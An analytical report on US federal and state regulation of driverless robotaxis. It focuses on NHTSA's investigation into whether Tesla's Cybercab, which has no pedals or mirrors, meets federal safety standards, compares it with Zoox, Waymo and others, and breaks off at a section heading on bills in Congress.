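Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla deployed dozens of Cybercabs in Austin on the first day. CarScoops' *Tesla Offers Rides In A Car With No Wheel Or Pedals* put the number of registered cars at 45. By 11 October, Tesla had more than 300 in service there, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (Tesla passes 300 Cybercabs in Austin, 2026). If both figures are right, Tesla added about 255 cars in 38 days. At that rate it would add some 2,450 in a year, so the cap on exempt vehicles would not yet have limited it.

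Dallas became the second city with Cybercab service on 19 November. On 2 December, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the Cybercab still ran only in Austin and Dallas and that Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December. Passengers in Tesla's other cities get a Model Y. Tesla has concentrated its service in Texas and Florida, which have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states.

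NHTSA has two open files involving the Cybercab, one of which concerns its certification. The other, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), began with a petition of 23 September alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Y and Cybercab, drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. This second file is about how the automated system drives, so its outcome will not settle whether Tesla could certify the Cybercab.

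### What NHTSA asked

NHTSA opened an audit query into the Cybercab's certification on 3 September, the day the service began, and announced it the next day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency estimated that the query covers 1,000 cars. It wrote that they lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls" and that it would consider how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Opening the query was not a finding that Tesla had broken the law.

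A week later, NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated 10 September, with 21 requests. Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that a special order is a legal demand, unlike an audit query, which is a request for information. A responsible officer of the company must swear that the answers are complete and correct.

NHTSA first asks how Tesla certified the car. Tesla must list the standards it certified the car to and explain how it decided which ones apply. For each standard, it must state whether it used physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis. It must also provide any information suggesting the cars do not comply, even from tests it considers invalid.

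Request 10 addresses the main legal issue. Part 571 contains the standards and specifies which apply to passenger cars. NHTSA asks Tesla to list any of these that the company thinks do not apply to the Cybercab, including any it thinks do not apply because the agency wrote them for human drivers. Tesla must also state whether its certification depends on that view. If it does, the dispute is mainly about how to read the rules, and test data will not resolve it.

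In three other requests, NHTSA asks about temporarily attached controls, including whether a person can drive the Cybercab with them and whether Tesla relied on them to certify it. If it did, Tesla must explain how it could lawfully remove them, since section 30122(b) forbids a manufacturer to make required safety equipment inoperative. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* notes that these questions do not establish that Tesla did any of this.

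NHTSA also asks about particular equipment. The order names at least five standards, and NHTSA has exempted Zoox from parts of three of them.

| Standard | What NHTSA asks about the Cybercab | Zoox exempt from part of it |
|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Whether it has the required controls, telltales and indicators | No |
| No. 102, gear selection | Whether it displays the gear position | No |
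| No. 108, lamps | Whether it has a hand-operated turn signal control, and whether turning the steering wheel back cancels the signal | Yes |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Whether it has an inside mirror, an outside mirror and a rear-view image | Yes |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | How it complies without a foot-operated service brake | Yes |

NHTSA's bluntest request concerns the brakes. According to CarScoops, the agency reminds Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with the foot control provision if the car has no foot-operated service brake. NHTSA also asks how the cars comply without an exemption. These requests suggest fairly clearly that the agency, for now, doubts the cars comply.

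The penalties of up to $139 million that Lambert's article mentions are for failing to answer the order fully and truthfully, whether or not the car complies. The fine is at most $27,874 a day, so a single continuing failure would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum of $139,356,994. The criminal penalty for falsifying or withholding information, which can be up to 15 years in prison, is a more serious threat to Tesla's officers.

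### Tesla's confidential answer

The answers were originally due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, until 25 November, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported the new date and Tesla's plan to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year.

Tesla responded, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." A company may ask NHTSA to keep trade secrets and similar material from the public, but the agency decides whether the request is justified. Test results and software details may well deserve protection. The case for withholding the answers about mirrors seems weaker, since anyone in Austin can look at the car. NHTSA could also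 reasonably insist on publishing at least Tesla's view of which federal rules apply to it, because that is a legal argument.

The public therefore knows only the outline of Tesla's position. The company told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all "applicable" standards, and before the launch it had said that it relied on self-certification, according to Fortune. Every carmaker self-certifies, so the earlier statement does not explain why this particular car complies. The statement to NHTSA is more informative if Tesla means that some standards do not apply to the car, as Lambert and CarScoops both suspect. By early December NHTSA had announced no conclusion.

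### Whether a car without a pedal can meet the brake standard

Tesla's best argument is probably that the foot control requirement presupposes a driver, which the regulations define as the person seated behind the steering control. The Cybercab has no such seat, so the requirement would not apply. Tesla could add that No. 135 is meant to ensure safe braking, which the car can do without a pedal. It could also cite the Vehicle Safety Act, which requires NHTSA to consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle it covers. NHTSA now says that a pedal in a driverless car could be dangerous.

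The text of No. 135 is a serious problem for this argument because the sentence on the foot control doesn't mention a driver. It describes equipment that the car must have, and the standard applies to passenger cars without an exception for automated ones. Tesla's point about appropriateness is a good reason for NHTSA to amend the standard, but it doesn't allow a manufacturer to ignore it in the meantime. The period for challenging the standard in court ended soon after NHTSA issued it in 1995.

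NHTSA rejected a similar argument in February 2016, when it answered a letter from Google, which was then developing a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency was willing to treat the automated system as the "driver" for the purposes of some standards. But it would not interpret No. 135 as allowing brakes without a foot control, and it told Google that this would require an exemption or a change to the rule.

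NHTSA's more recent decisions also suggest that the foot control requirement in No. 135 applies to a car that nobody can drive. If it did not, Zoox would not have needed the exemption from part of No. 135 that NHTSA granted in July 2026, and the June proposal would have little to remove.

Attaching a pedal to test the brakes and taking it off before the car went into service might not solve Tesla's problem. Tesla would have removed required equipment if the pedal was part of the certified car. If the pedal was only a test tool, the car itself would never have had a foot control. Tesla would have to explain why neither description fits.

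Temporary controls could also make it unclear whether the Cybercab qualifies for the proposed relief. In its June announcement, NHTSA said the relief was for vehicles "designed never to be operated by a human", and a Cybercab with sockets for a steering wheel and pedals might not fit that description. The definition in the regulations is more helpful to Tesla. It depends on whether an occupant has controls in position to use, so a car with empty sockets probably counts as having none. NHTSA could clarify in the final rule how it treats controls that only technicians attach.

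### The mirrors

Standard No. 111 requires one inside mirror and one outside mirror, both of "unit magnification", meaning that they are flat and show objects at their natural size. NHTSA's file describes the Cybercab as having no permanently attached mirrors.

Tesla's argument is somewhat better for mirrors than for brakes. The standard specifies what a mirror must show by reference to the driver's eyes and seat. The Cybercab has no driver, so a tester would not know where to measure from, and no mirror could provide the required view. Still, the standard first requires the car to have the mirrors and then describes what they must show. A court could find that the description makes no sense for this car and still hold that the mirrors are missing. Zoox needed an exemption from this standard too.

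The rear-view image and the gear display in No. 102 are easier problems, because Tesla could show both on a screen in the cabin. Mirrors would also be cheaper to add than a working brake pedal. Tesla's decision to leave off the mirrors suggests that it is relying on a general argument about cars without drivers, and not merely on a clever reading of the brake standard. A general argument would cover all the requirements, but if NHTSA or a court rejected it, Tesla would be in violation of several standards.

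Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, saw the Zoox decision as helpful to Tesla. He told Axios that NHTSA had put on record that the performance of the automated system "is not a central consideration of meeting the standards". This spares Tesla an argument over its camera-only system, which critics have long questioned. But Tesla's difficulty is the missing equipment, and the Zoox decision hurts its case on that point.

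The case against certification looks considerably stronger than the case for it, especially for the brakes. Tesla's confidential answer may contain evidence or arguments that change this, but the company would still need to explain why a sentence that NHTSA has read the same way for ten years does not rule out certification.

### If NHTSA accepts the certification

NHTSA is unlikely to close the query by openly endorsing Tesla's reading. That would make it hard to hold other manufacturers to the foot control requirement, and Zoox could object to accepting reporting duties and a production cap in return for relief that, under that reading, it never needed.

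The agency could also wait until the new rules are in force and then close the investigation without deciding the legal point. It did something similar with Zoox. Gear Live (2026) notes that NHTSA asked Zoox the same question about its process and data. That investigation took 29 months. If the Tesla investigation takes as long, it will end in February 2029, when the brake rule could have been in force for about two years.

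Delay therefore favours Tesla, which can keep carrying passengers while NHTSA studies its answers. Axios notes that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove barriers to automated vehicles and may disagree mainly about the pace, so NHTSA may be reluctant to stop Tesla's cars a few months before legalising the design. But if NHTSA lets the matter drop, other manufacturers will have less reason to apply for an exemption. Zoox spent almost a year on its application and accepted detailed conditions, while Tesla has so far avoided both.

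### If NHTSA finds noncompliance

If NHTSA concludes that the cars do not comply, it must by law first issue an initial decision and give Tesla a chance to respond. After a final decision, it can order Tesla to notify owners and remedy the fault free of charge by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding its price. Tesla could also recall the cars itself, as most manufacturers do before NHTSA orders a recall, or contest the decision in court.

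Tesla has fixed many past recalls with only a software update, but it could not add a brake pedal that way. Denholm's 2025 remark implies that Tesla could build the car with controls. Adding them to finished cars would be harder, and those cars would also need mirrors. Tesla might find it cheaper to withdraw the cars from service and wait for NHTSA to approve another solution.

Selling a non-complying vehicle or putting it into commerce can also bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 for each vehicle. For the 1,000 cars in NHTSA's estimate, that is about $28 million if the agency counts one violation per car. The overall maximum is again $139 million, which Tesla would reach at about 5,000 cars. NHTSA considers the circumstances when it sets a penalty and often settles for less. Tesla can probably afford the fine, so an order to stop would hurt it more. NHTSA would need the Justice Department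 to seek such an order in court if Tesla refused to stop. The query itself has not taken the cars off the road.

Tesla could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. It might argue that its reading of the standards was reasonable, even if wrong. But it cannot plead ignorance of the facts, since it designed the car without a pedal. The defence is also weaker for cars certified after 10 September, when Tesla received NHTSA's written view of the foot control requirement. Tesla expanded its fleet after receiving it.

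### A late exemption

Tesla could still apply for a commercial exemption. It builds far too many cars to claim economic hardship, but the Cybercab is electric, so it might qualify for an exemption as a low-emission vehicle. Tesla could also try to show, as Zoox did, that the car is as safe overall as one that complies. In July NHTSA changed its rules so that an exemption can cover vehicles already built, and the roughly 1,000 existing Cybercabs would fit under the limit of 2,500.

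Zoox waited 342 days for its exemption. If Tesla applied on 1 January 2027 and waited as long, it would have a decision in December 2027. The new guidance might shorten the wait, but while it waited, Tesla would still be asking for relief from standards that it claims to meet. Zoox faced the same contradiction and had to give up its statements of compliance. NHTSA would have to decide whether to tolerate paid rides until Tesla received a commercial exemption.

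An exemption would also limit what Tesla could do with the cars. Zoox may not sell its exempt vehicles to the public, and if NHTSA imposed the same terms on Tesla, the company could not sell exempt cars to private buyers. Tesla therefore has good reason to avoid an exemption unless a finding of noncompliance leaves it little choice.

### Whether a final rule could cure cars already built

Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, expected the final brake rule later in 2026, but it had not appeared by 3 December. Once issued, the rule will help Tesla with the cars it builds from the effective date onwards, but will probably not make earlier ones lawful.

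A vehicle must meet the standards that applied when its manufacturer built it. The certification label declares that the vehicle conforms to the standards "in effect on the date of manufacture", which is the month and year in which the manufacturer finished the main assembly. Tesla therefore could not bring a car built before the amendment under the new standards by relabeling it. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*, that an agency generally needs express authority from Congress to make a rule retroactive, and the Vehicle Safety Act doesn't appear to give NHTSA that authority.

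To avoid a recall, a manufacturer may petition NHTSA to find that a noncompliance is "inconsequential" to safety. If the agency agrees, the manufacturer doesn't have to notify owners or repair the cars. Tesla would have a strong case on the pedal once NHTSA adopted a rule saying that such cars are as safe without one. It could not make the same argument about mirrors until the agency reached a similar conclusion about them.

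But this procedure would help Tesla less than it would help an ordinary carmaker. NHTSA's settled position is that a finding of inconsequentiality covers only vehicles that the manufacturer no longer controlled when it determined that they did not comply. Tesla runs nearly all its Cybercabs itself, so the finding would cover the cars it had sold to private owners but not its robotaxis. The finding also would not cancel penalties for having put the cars into commerce.

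For cars that Tesla keeps, an exemption would be a better legal remedy than the final rule, because NHTSA can now apply exemptions to finished vehicles. The agency could also settle with Tesla, which would pay a penalty and accept conditions on its existing fleet. A settlement might be the most practical solution if the new rule is close, but keeping the old cars in service would still require a lawful basis, probably an exemption.

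The cars that Tesla builds after a final brake rule would also face regulatory obstacles. In its September announcement, NHTSA listed rear-view mirrors among the subjects of its eight rulemakings, but by December it had not published a proposal on them. Until NHTSA amends No. 111, a new Cybercab without mirrors would raise the same issue as the present ones. The questions about warning displays and the stability control test would still apply. Tesla could remove some of these obstacles itself by adding the equipment, most obviously mirrors.

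### Sales to private buyers

The Cybercab was not yet on sale when the service began in September, WardsAuto noted. On Tesla's October earnings call, Lars Moravy, the vice president of engineering, said that production was going into the company's own robotaxi fleet. He also confirmed that the first customers would get their cars by the end of 2026. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* reports that Tesla described these deliveries as small and meant to study how ownership and fleet management work once the cars leave its direct control.

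On 13 November, Tesla announced that it was inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab for personal use, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026). TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) reported that owners must also pay $299 a month for a subscription, without which the car will not move. Muller (2026) warned in *Tesla's Cybercab* that owners may have little control over how they use the car.

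Section 30112 forbids a company to sell a vehicle that does not comply, or to "offer for sale" one. If the Cybercab fails a standard, Tesla could therefore be in breach before it delivers a car to a customer, provided that the invitations count as offers. Even if they do not, its robotaxi service would be unlawful, because the same section also forbids putting such vehicles into interstate commerce.

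Private sales would shift some of the consequences of a recall to owners. Tesla can take its own robotaxis off the road at its own expense. A private owner would be entitled to a free remedy but might have no usable car until Tesla developed it. If Tesla had to disable the automated system, the owner of an ordinary Tesla could still drive the car, but a Cybercab owner could not because it has no manual controls.

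### What the June proposal did for Tesla

The Next Web called Tesla the biggest beneficiary of the June proposal. That may prove true, but the proposal gave Tesla no right to sell or operate the Cybercab. It concerned only the brakes, and the foot control requirement stayed in force while NHTSA considered the comments. Tesla launched the car based on its own certification, which it would have needed even without the proposal.

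The proposal meant Tesla could be more confident that a design without pedals would become lawful, which would help it decide whether to build thousands of the cars. It also gives Tesla an argument for a modest penalty, since NHTSA has tentatively concluded that removing the pedal would not reduce safety. But the agency's explanation of why it needs to amend No. 135 is also good evidence that the present text covers the Cybercab.

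The final rule could be especially valuable for private sales. The proposal would apply equally to vehicles owned by taxi companies and by families. Tesla could sell any number of complying cars, whereas an exemption would cap production and might prohibit sales to the public. However, a customer who takes delivery in December 2026 will own a car that Tesla built while the foot control requirement was in force.

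## Waymo and other companies that keep manual controls

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and its cars have a steering wheel and pedals. It therefore needs neither an exemption nor the amendments NHTSA proposed in 2026. The safety standards require a brake pedal but don't require a human to use it, so the driver's seat can stay empty wherever state law allows.

Most robotaxis on American roads have steering wheels and brake pedals. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that autonomous vehicles "generally do not have steering wheels or brake pedals", but this is true only of the vehicles in the June proposal. Waymo, which keeps manual controls, had about 4,000 cars in October, when Tesla had just over 300 Cybercabs in Austin. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the end of July.

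### Waymo's cars, cities and fleet

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has relied mainly on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV, since 2020. It is now adding the Ojai, a four-seat minivan (Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026)). Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the basic vehicle, and Waymo installs the sensors and computers in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with another state agency, shows that California's motor vehicle department had approved the Ojai by late January. By August, all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco could use it, and about 300 were in commercial service (AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026)). A version of the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an ordinary electric car, will follow (EV Magazine's *Meet the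 Ojai*).

The number of cities with Waymo service has grown quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities at the start of September, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported 15 metropolitan areas in October. Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa has been able to hail a ride since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

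States can still restrict Waymo's cars even though they have manual controls. In November, Waymo took its cars off highways nationwide after California banned them from highways in the state, according to *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026).

Waymo needs no exemption, so it can plan to grow faster than the cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would allow. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will pay for them partly with $5 billion of new debt. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo meets both goals, it will add 12,000 cars in 2027, nearly five times the cap. Under the cap, growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 would take more than six years.

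### Why Waymo still has a wheel and pedals

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, which in 2014 presented a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. In a February 2016 letter to the project, NHTSA insisted on a foot control for the brakes. Waymo retired the prototype in 2017 and put its system into Chrysler minivans that kept their factory controls.

Waymo remained interested in vehicles without manual controls. In August 2019, when NHTSA was asking how to adapt the standards, Waymo replied that the agency "should move promptly to remove barriers while ensuring safety", Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The letter also asked NHTSA to give priority to adapting rules that assume a human driver, to allow the "timely deployment" of vehicles without manual controls, according to Digital Trends. When Waymo announced its partnership with Geely in 2021, its pictures of the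 planned vehicle showed no steering wheel or pedals.

The Waymo vehicle that entered service in 2026 has a steering wheel and pedals. This is most likely because Waymo had to settle the design and prepare a factory long before NHTSA published the brake proposal. Without pedals, Waymo would have had to apply for an exemption, which caps the number of vehicles, or certify the car on a disputed reading of the rules, as Tesla later did. Keeping the pedals allowed Waymo to expand without waiting for NHTSA.

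The Ojai's steering wheel is removable, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*. This gives Waymo little legal advantage today, because the brake standard requires a pedal even without a wheel. After a final rule, the removable wheel could make it easier to design a version without controls. Waymo would also have to leave out the pedals, since a pedal alone may count as a manual control.

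Waymo would also have an advantage in testing such a version. It could run the existing stability control test on an Ojai with a steering wheel and use the results as evidence for an otherwise identical Ojai without one, a method that NHTSA considered in 2019. Tesla and Zoox have no production model with manual controls that they could use this way.

The rule would be less useful for cars already in the fleet. The pedals in today's Ojais are required equipment, which a manufacturer may not disable. Waymo would therefore probably build new cars without controls and leave its existing ones unchanged, unless NHTSA allowed it to convert them.

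Bloomberg News' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* lists Waymo with Tesla and Zoox among the companies whose purpose-built robotaxis the change could help. In Waymo's case, only a future model could benefit. Its plan to use the Ioniq 5 suggests that it expects to use cars with ordinary controls for years, whatever NHTSA decides.

### Robotaxis from Lucid and Volkswagen

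Nuro, which received the first commercial exemption for its small delivery vehicle, has since turned to supplying its automated system for other companies' cars. In July 2025 it announced a robotaxi with the carmaker Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber. The vehicle is a Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV also sold to private drivers, and it keeps the steering wheel and pedals. Uber planned to put at least 20,000 on the road over six years, an average of more than 3,300 a year. At that rate, a version that needed an exemption would exceed the annual cap.

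Volkswagen has also kept the driver's seat and controls in the ID. Buzz AD, an automated version of its electric van. In April 2025 Volkswagen and Uber announced plans to deploy thousands of these vans in American cities over ten years, starting in Los Angeles.

Both carmakers start with a model they already build for human drivers, so they can reuse much of the engineering and test data behind its certification. They still have to make sure that the automated version complies, because a new braking computer could affect stopping distances, for example, or sensors could block a lamp. But these are familiar problems, and the vehicle still has the brake pedal needed for the braking test.

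The 2026 proposals would still affect these companies slightly. They could use a non-friction parking brake and fit the cyan lamps, but they would have to keep their mirrors, wipers and driver's displays.

### Heavy trucks

The June proposal would not help makers of driverless heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1997) extended Standard No. 135 from passenger cars to light trucks and buses, but only up to 3,500 kg (7,716 pounds). A loaded tractor-trailer on an interstate can weigh 80,000 pounds.

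Heavier vehicles with hydraulic brakes fall under Standard No. 105, and those with air brakes, including nearly all long-distance trucks, fall under No. 121. No. 136 covers stability control on large trucks and buses. NHTSA has had all three studied but has proposed no changes to them.

Copying the light-vehicle amendment into No. 121 would not be enough, because air brakes work differently. Compressed air takes time to travel through the lines, so No. 121 limits the delay. In a truck, the pressure in each brake chamber must reach 60 pounds per square inch within 0.45 seconds of the first movement of the brake control. For a truck without a pedal, NHTSA would have to measure that time from another starting point, such as the electronic command to brake. The standard also requires a parking brake control that a person can operate from the normal driving position, and a truck without a cab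 has no such position.

Most developers avoid the problem by using conventional trucks. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with tractors that kept their cab and controls. Within weeks, the trucks' manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for an observer to return to the driver's seat, and Aurora was able to put one there immediately because the trucks still had that seat.

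PlusAI, another developer, supplies its system for truck makers to install at the factory, and its test trucks are also conventional tractors. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, the company aims for commercial service in 2027 and put its "Safety Case Readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026. This is PlusAI's own measure of progress on its safety case, the documented argument that the truck is safe enough, so outsiders can't compare it with another company's figure.

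The Swedish company Einride has built an electric truck with no cab. In 2022 NHTSA allowed it to operate the truck on US public roads for a trial. Wider commercial use would need a commercial exemption or changes to the heavy-vehicle standards.

### What a company gains by removing the controls

Removing the manual controls would give passengers some space, though designers can do a lot for the cabin while keeping them, as in Waymo's Ojai. *Same Driver, new vehicle* (Waymo, 2026) advertises the Ojai's low step, "completely flat floor" and cabin like "a living room on wheels". But Waymo can't let passengers use the driver's seat and tells them to stay out of it, whereas all four seats in the Zoox robotaxi are for passengers and face each other. No maker appears to have published how much usable space the controls take up.

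Removing the wheel and pedals probably saves little on parts, though there seems to be no public figure for the controls alone. Morgan Stanley estimated that an Ojai costs about $125,000 and an I-PACE robotaxi about $200,000, The Next Web reported. The basic Ojai reportedly costs $38,000, compared with $75,000 for the Jaguar, and its driving hardware should cost less than $20,000. Together, that is less than half of Morgan Stanley's total for the Ojai, so the estimates evidently don't measure the same thing. Either way, Waymo achieved most of its savings through cheaper vehicles and fewer sensors, while keeping the wheel and pedals.

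If the controls cost $1,000 per car, removing them would save 0.8% of Morgan Stanley's estimate, or $20 million on a fleet of 20,000. But a company would first have to pay for a redesigned cabin and new tests. Omitting the controls makes more financial sense for a model designed without them from the start, such as the Cybercab, especially if the company builds hundreds of thousands.

NHTSA's main safety argument for allowing cars without a pedal is that passengers could not interfere with the driving. Waymo could provide the best evidence on this. By May it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, all in cars with pedals, and it could count how often passengers touched them. Without such a count, it is hard to tell whether interference is a real problem or a rare one. Waymo's volume of rides suggests that the risk is at least manageable.

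### What it loses

The biggest drawback of removing manual controls is that nobody can drive the car when the automated system can't. Developers normally start in a new city with an employee behind the wheel who can correct the system's mistakes. A company whose production cars have no manual controls needs other vehicles for this work, or temporary controls like those NHTSA has asked Tesla about.

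Manual controls are also useful after a software failure. In May, Waymo paused service in five cities because a software update had failed to keep its cars out of standing water. If a fault forced a company to switch off its system, employees could drive cars with manual controls back to the depot, while cars without them would need a tow truck, or a remote operator if the system still accepted commands.

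Manual controls help in an emergency only after someone reaches the car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed and obstructed traffic, even though the cars had steering wheels. A police officer or an employee who reaches a stranded Waymo can use the controls to move it under its own power, and AAMVA wants NHTSA to preserve that ability.

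Resale value is harder to assess because there appear to be no published prices for retired robotaxis, with or without manual controls. In principle, Waymo could remove the sensors from an I-PACE and sell it as a used car. An Ojai would be harder to sell in the United States, where Zeekr doesn't sell cars to consumers and the government is tightening restrictions on Chinese software in connected vehicles. A car without controls is worth little to a buyer who can't also get a working automated system and permission to use it.

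Manual controls are probably worth the space and parts they require while a company is still entering new cities and correcting its software. Removing them makes more sense once employees rarely need to drive the cars.

| Vehicle | Controls fitted | Legal route | What a final brake rule would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE and Ojai | Steering wheel and pedals; removable wheel in the Ojai | Certification under the existing standards | Nothing required; a future Ojai could omit the pedals if it also met or escaped the other standards |
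| Lucid Gravity with Nuro's system, for Uber | Steering wheel and pedals | Certification under the existing standards | Nothing required; more choice of parking brake |
| Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD | Steering wheel and pedals | Certification under the existing standards | Nothing required; more choice of parking brake |
| Zoox robotaxi | None | Commercial exemption until 31 July 2028 | New vehicles would no longer need the exemption from the foot brake requirement, but would still need others |
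| Tesla Cybercab | None permanently attached | Certification without an exemption, which NHTSA is investigating | New cars could comply without a brake pedal; questions about mirrors and other equipment would remain |
| Heavy trucks with Aurora's or PlusAI's system | Steering wheel and pedals in the conventional tractors used so far | Certification under the heavy-vehicle standards | Nothing, because No. 135 does not cover them |

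## State permits and bills in Congress

A federal amendment or exemption determines only whether a company may build, sell and put into commerce a car without a brake pedal. The state decides whether the car may drive with nobody in control on board and whether it may carry paying passengers. In 2026 members of Congress proposed to move part of that decision to the federal government, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

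### Federal and state powers

NHTSA regulates the vehicle, including its equipment, certification and recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic and insurance rules, and decide who may carry passengers for hire. These roles are fairly easy to separate for an ordinary car, because the state tests the driver and NHTSA regulates the brakes. A robotaxi's driver is part of the vehicle, so both governments have a claim to regulate it. NHTSA has no standard for how well an automated driving system drives, and some states have responded by requiring permits.

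An amended federal standard does not make a vehicle lawful on every road. New York, for example, has long required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism, which is impossible in a Cybercab. Because that rule governs driving rather than vehicle design, NHTSA's amendments would not displace it.

### If a state demanded a brake pedal

Federal law displaces some state rules under a doctrine called preemption. While a federal vehicle safety standard is in effect, section 30103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2022) lets a state or city keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical.

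A state may require a foot-operated service brake today because Standard No. 135 requires one. If NHTSA adopts its brake proposal, No. 135 would still apply to robotaxis but would require on-board systems to activate the brake. A state rule that still demanded a pedal in every robotaxi would cover the same aspect of performance as the federal standard and differ from it, so a court should hold the state rule invalid. Calling the pedal a condition of registration probably would not save the rule, since the effect on the design would be the same.

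The statute makes an exception that lets a government set a higher performance requirement for vehicles it buys for its own use. A city could try to require a pedal in its own driverless shuttles, but it would have to argue that a pedal counts as higher performance.

Windshield wipers are a harder case because NHTSA has proposed to exclude vehicles without manual controls from the federal wiper standard. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over trucks without antilock brakes because a lower court had struck down the federal requirement and nothing had replaced it. A state could similarly argue that it can require wipers on robotaxis because no federal wiper standard would apply to them. NHTSA could answer that this time it had deliberately decided the equipment was unnecessary. It would help if the agency addressed this in the final rule.

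Meeting a federal standard does not protect a company from every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt, because giving manufacturers a choice was not an important aim of that rule. NHTSA now argues that a pedal could endanger robotaxi passengers, which would help a manufacturer defend against a claim that it should have installed one. But the agency took no position on how passengers should be able to stop the car, so a claim over a missing stop button would have a better chance.

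### California

California has the most demanding procedure of the four states considered here. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning regular use by the public. To deploy a car without manual controls, a company must certify that the car meets the federal standards or show that NHTSA has exempted it. The company must also define where and in what conditions the car can drive, keep a communication link between the car and remote staff, give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the car, and carry $5 million in insurance or equivalent security.

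To charge fares, the company needs a second deployment permit in addition to the DMV's, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. The applicant submits a passenger safety plan, and other parties can object before the commission decides. The commission also runs a pilot programme in which companies may carry the public but not charge them.

NHTSA's July exemption gave Zoox the federal evidence it needs for a DMV deployment permit, but the company still lacked California's approval for paid rides at the time. Tesla has no exemption and would have to rely on its own certification of the Cybercab. The DMV could accept that, since the federal system is based on self-certification, or it might prefer to wait until NHTSA finishes investigating.

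The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds that the vehicles are unsafe, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

### Texas

Under a 2017 law, a company could run driverless cars in Texas without a special permit if the cars were registered and insured, recorded crash data and could obey traffic law. The legislature tightened the rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, and since late May 2026 a company has needed authorization from the Texas DMV to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver.

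Much of the application consists of the company's own statements. For example, the company must declare that the vehicle can obey Texas traffic law and stop safely on its own if the automated system fails, and that the system complies with applicable federal law and safety standards. The company must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. The DMV does not run a driving test, but it can restrict or withdraw the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Cities cannot add their own rules.

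Tesla needs this authorization for the Cybercab in Austin and Dallas, and would naturally base its statement about safety standards on its federal certification. If NHTSA concluded that the car does not comply, the statement would be harder to defend. Tesla could still argue that the Texas requirement applies to the automated system, which does not include the missing pedal and mirrors. Zoox could defend the same statement more easily, because NHTSA has exempted its vehicle from the requirements it does not meet.

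### Nevada and Florida

Nevada allows a fully automated vehicle to run without a human driver if it can bring itself to a safe stop after a failure. A company that wants to charge for rides needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which also regulates ride-hailing. Zoox therefore needed state permission as well as its federal exemption before it could start charging for its rides in Las Vegas.

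Florida has no special permit for robotaxis. A driverless vehicle registered there must meet the applicable federal standards, and one that carries passengers through a ride-hailing network needs at least $1 million in liability insurance. Florida also bars cities from adding requirements. Tesla's plan to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December therefore depended almost entirely on its own certification of the vehicle.

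None of these four states appears to have its own brake pedal requirement. They rely on the federal standards, so a final brake rule would apply in their permit systems without new state legislation. A federal finding against the Cybercab would likewise cause trouble for Tesla at the state level.

### The bills of 2026

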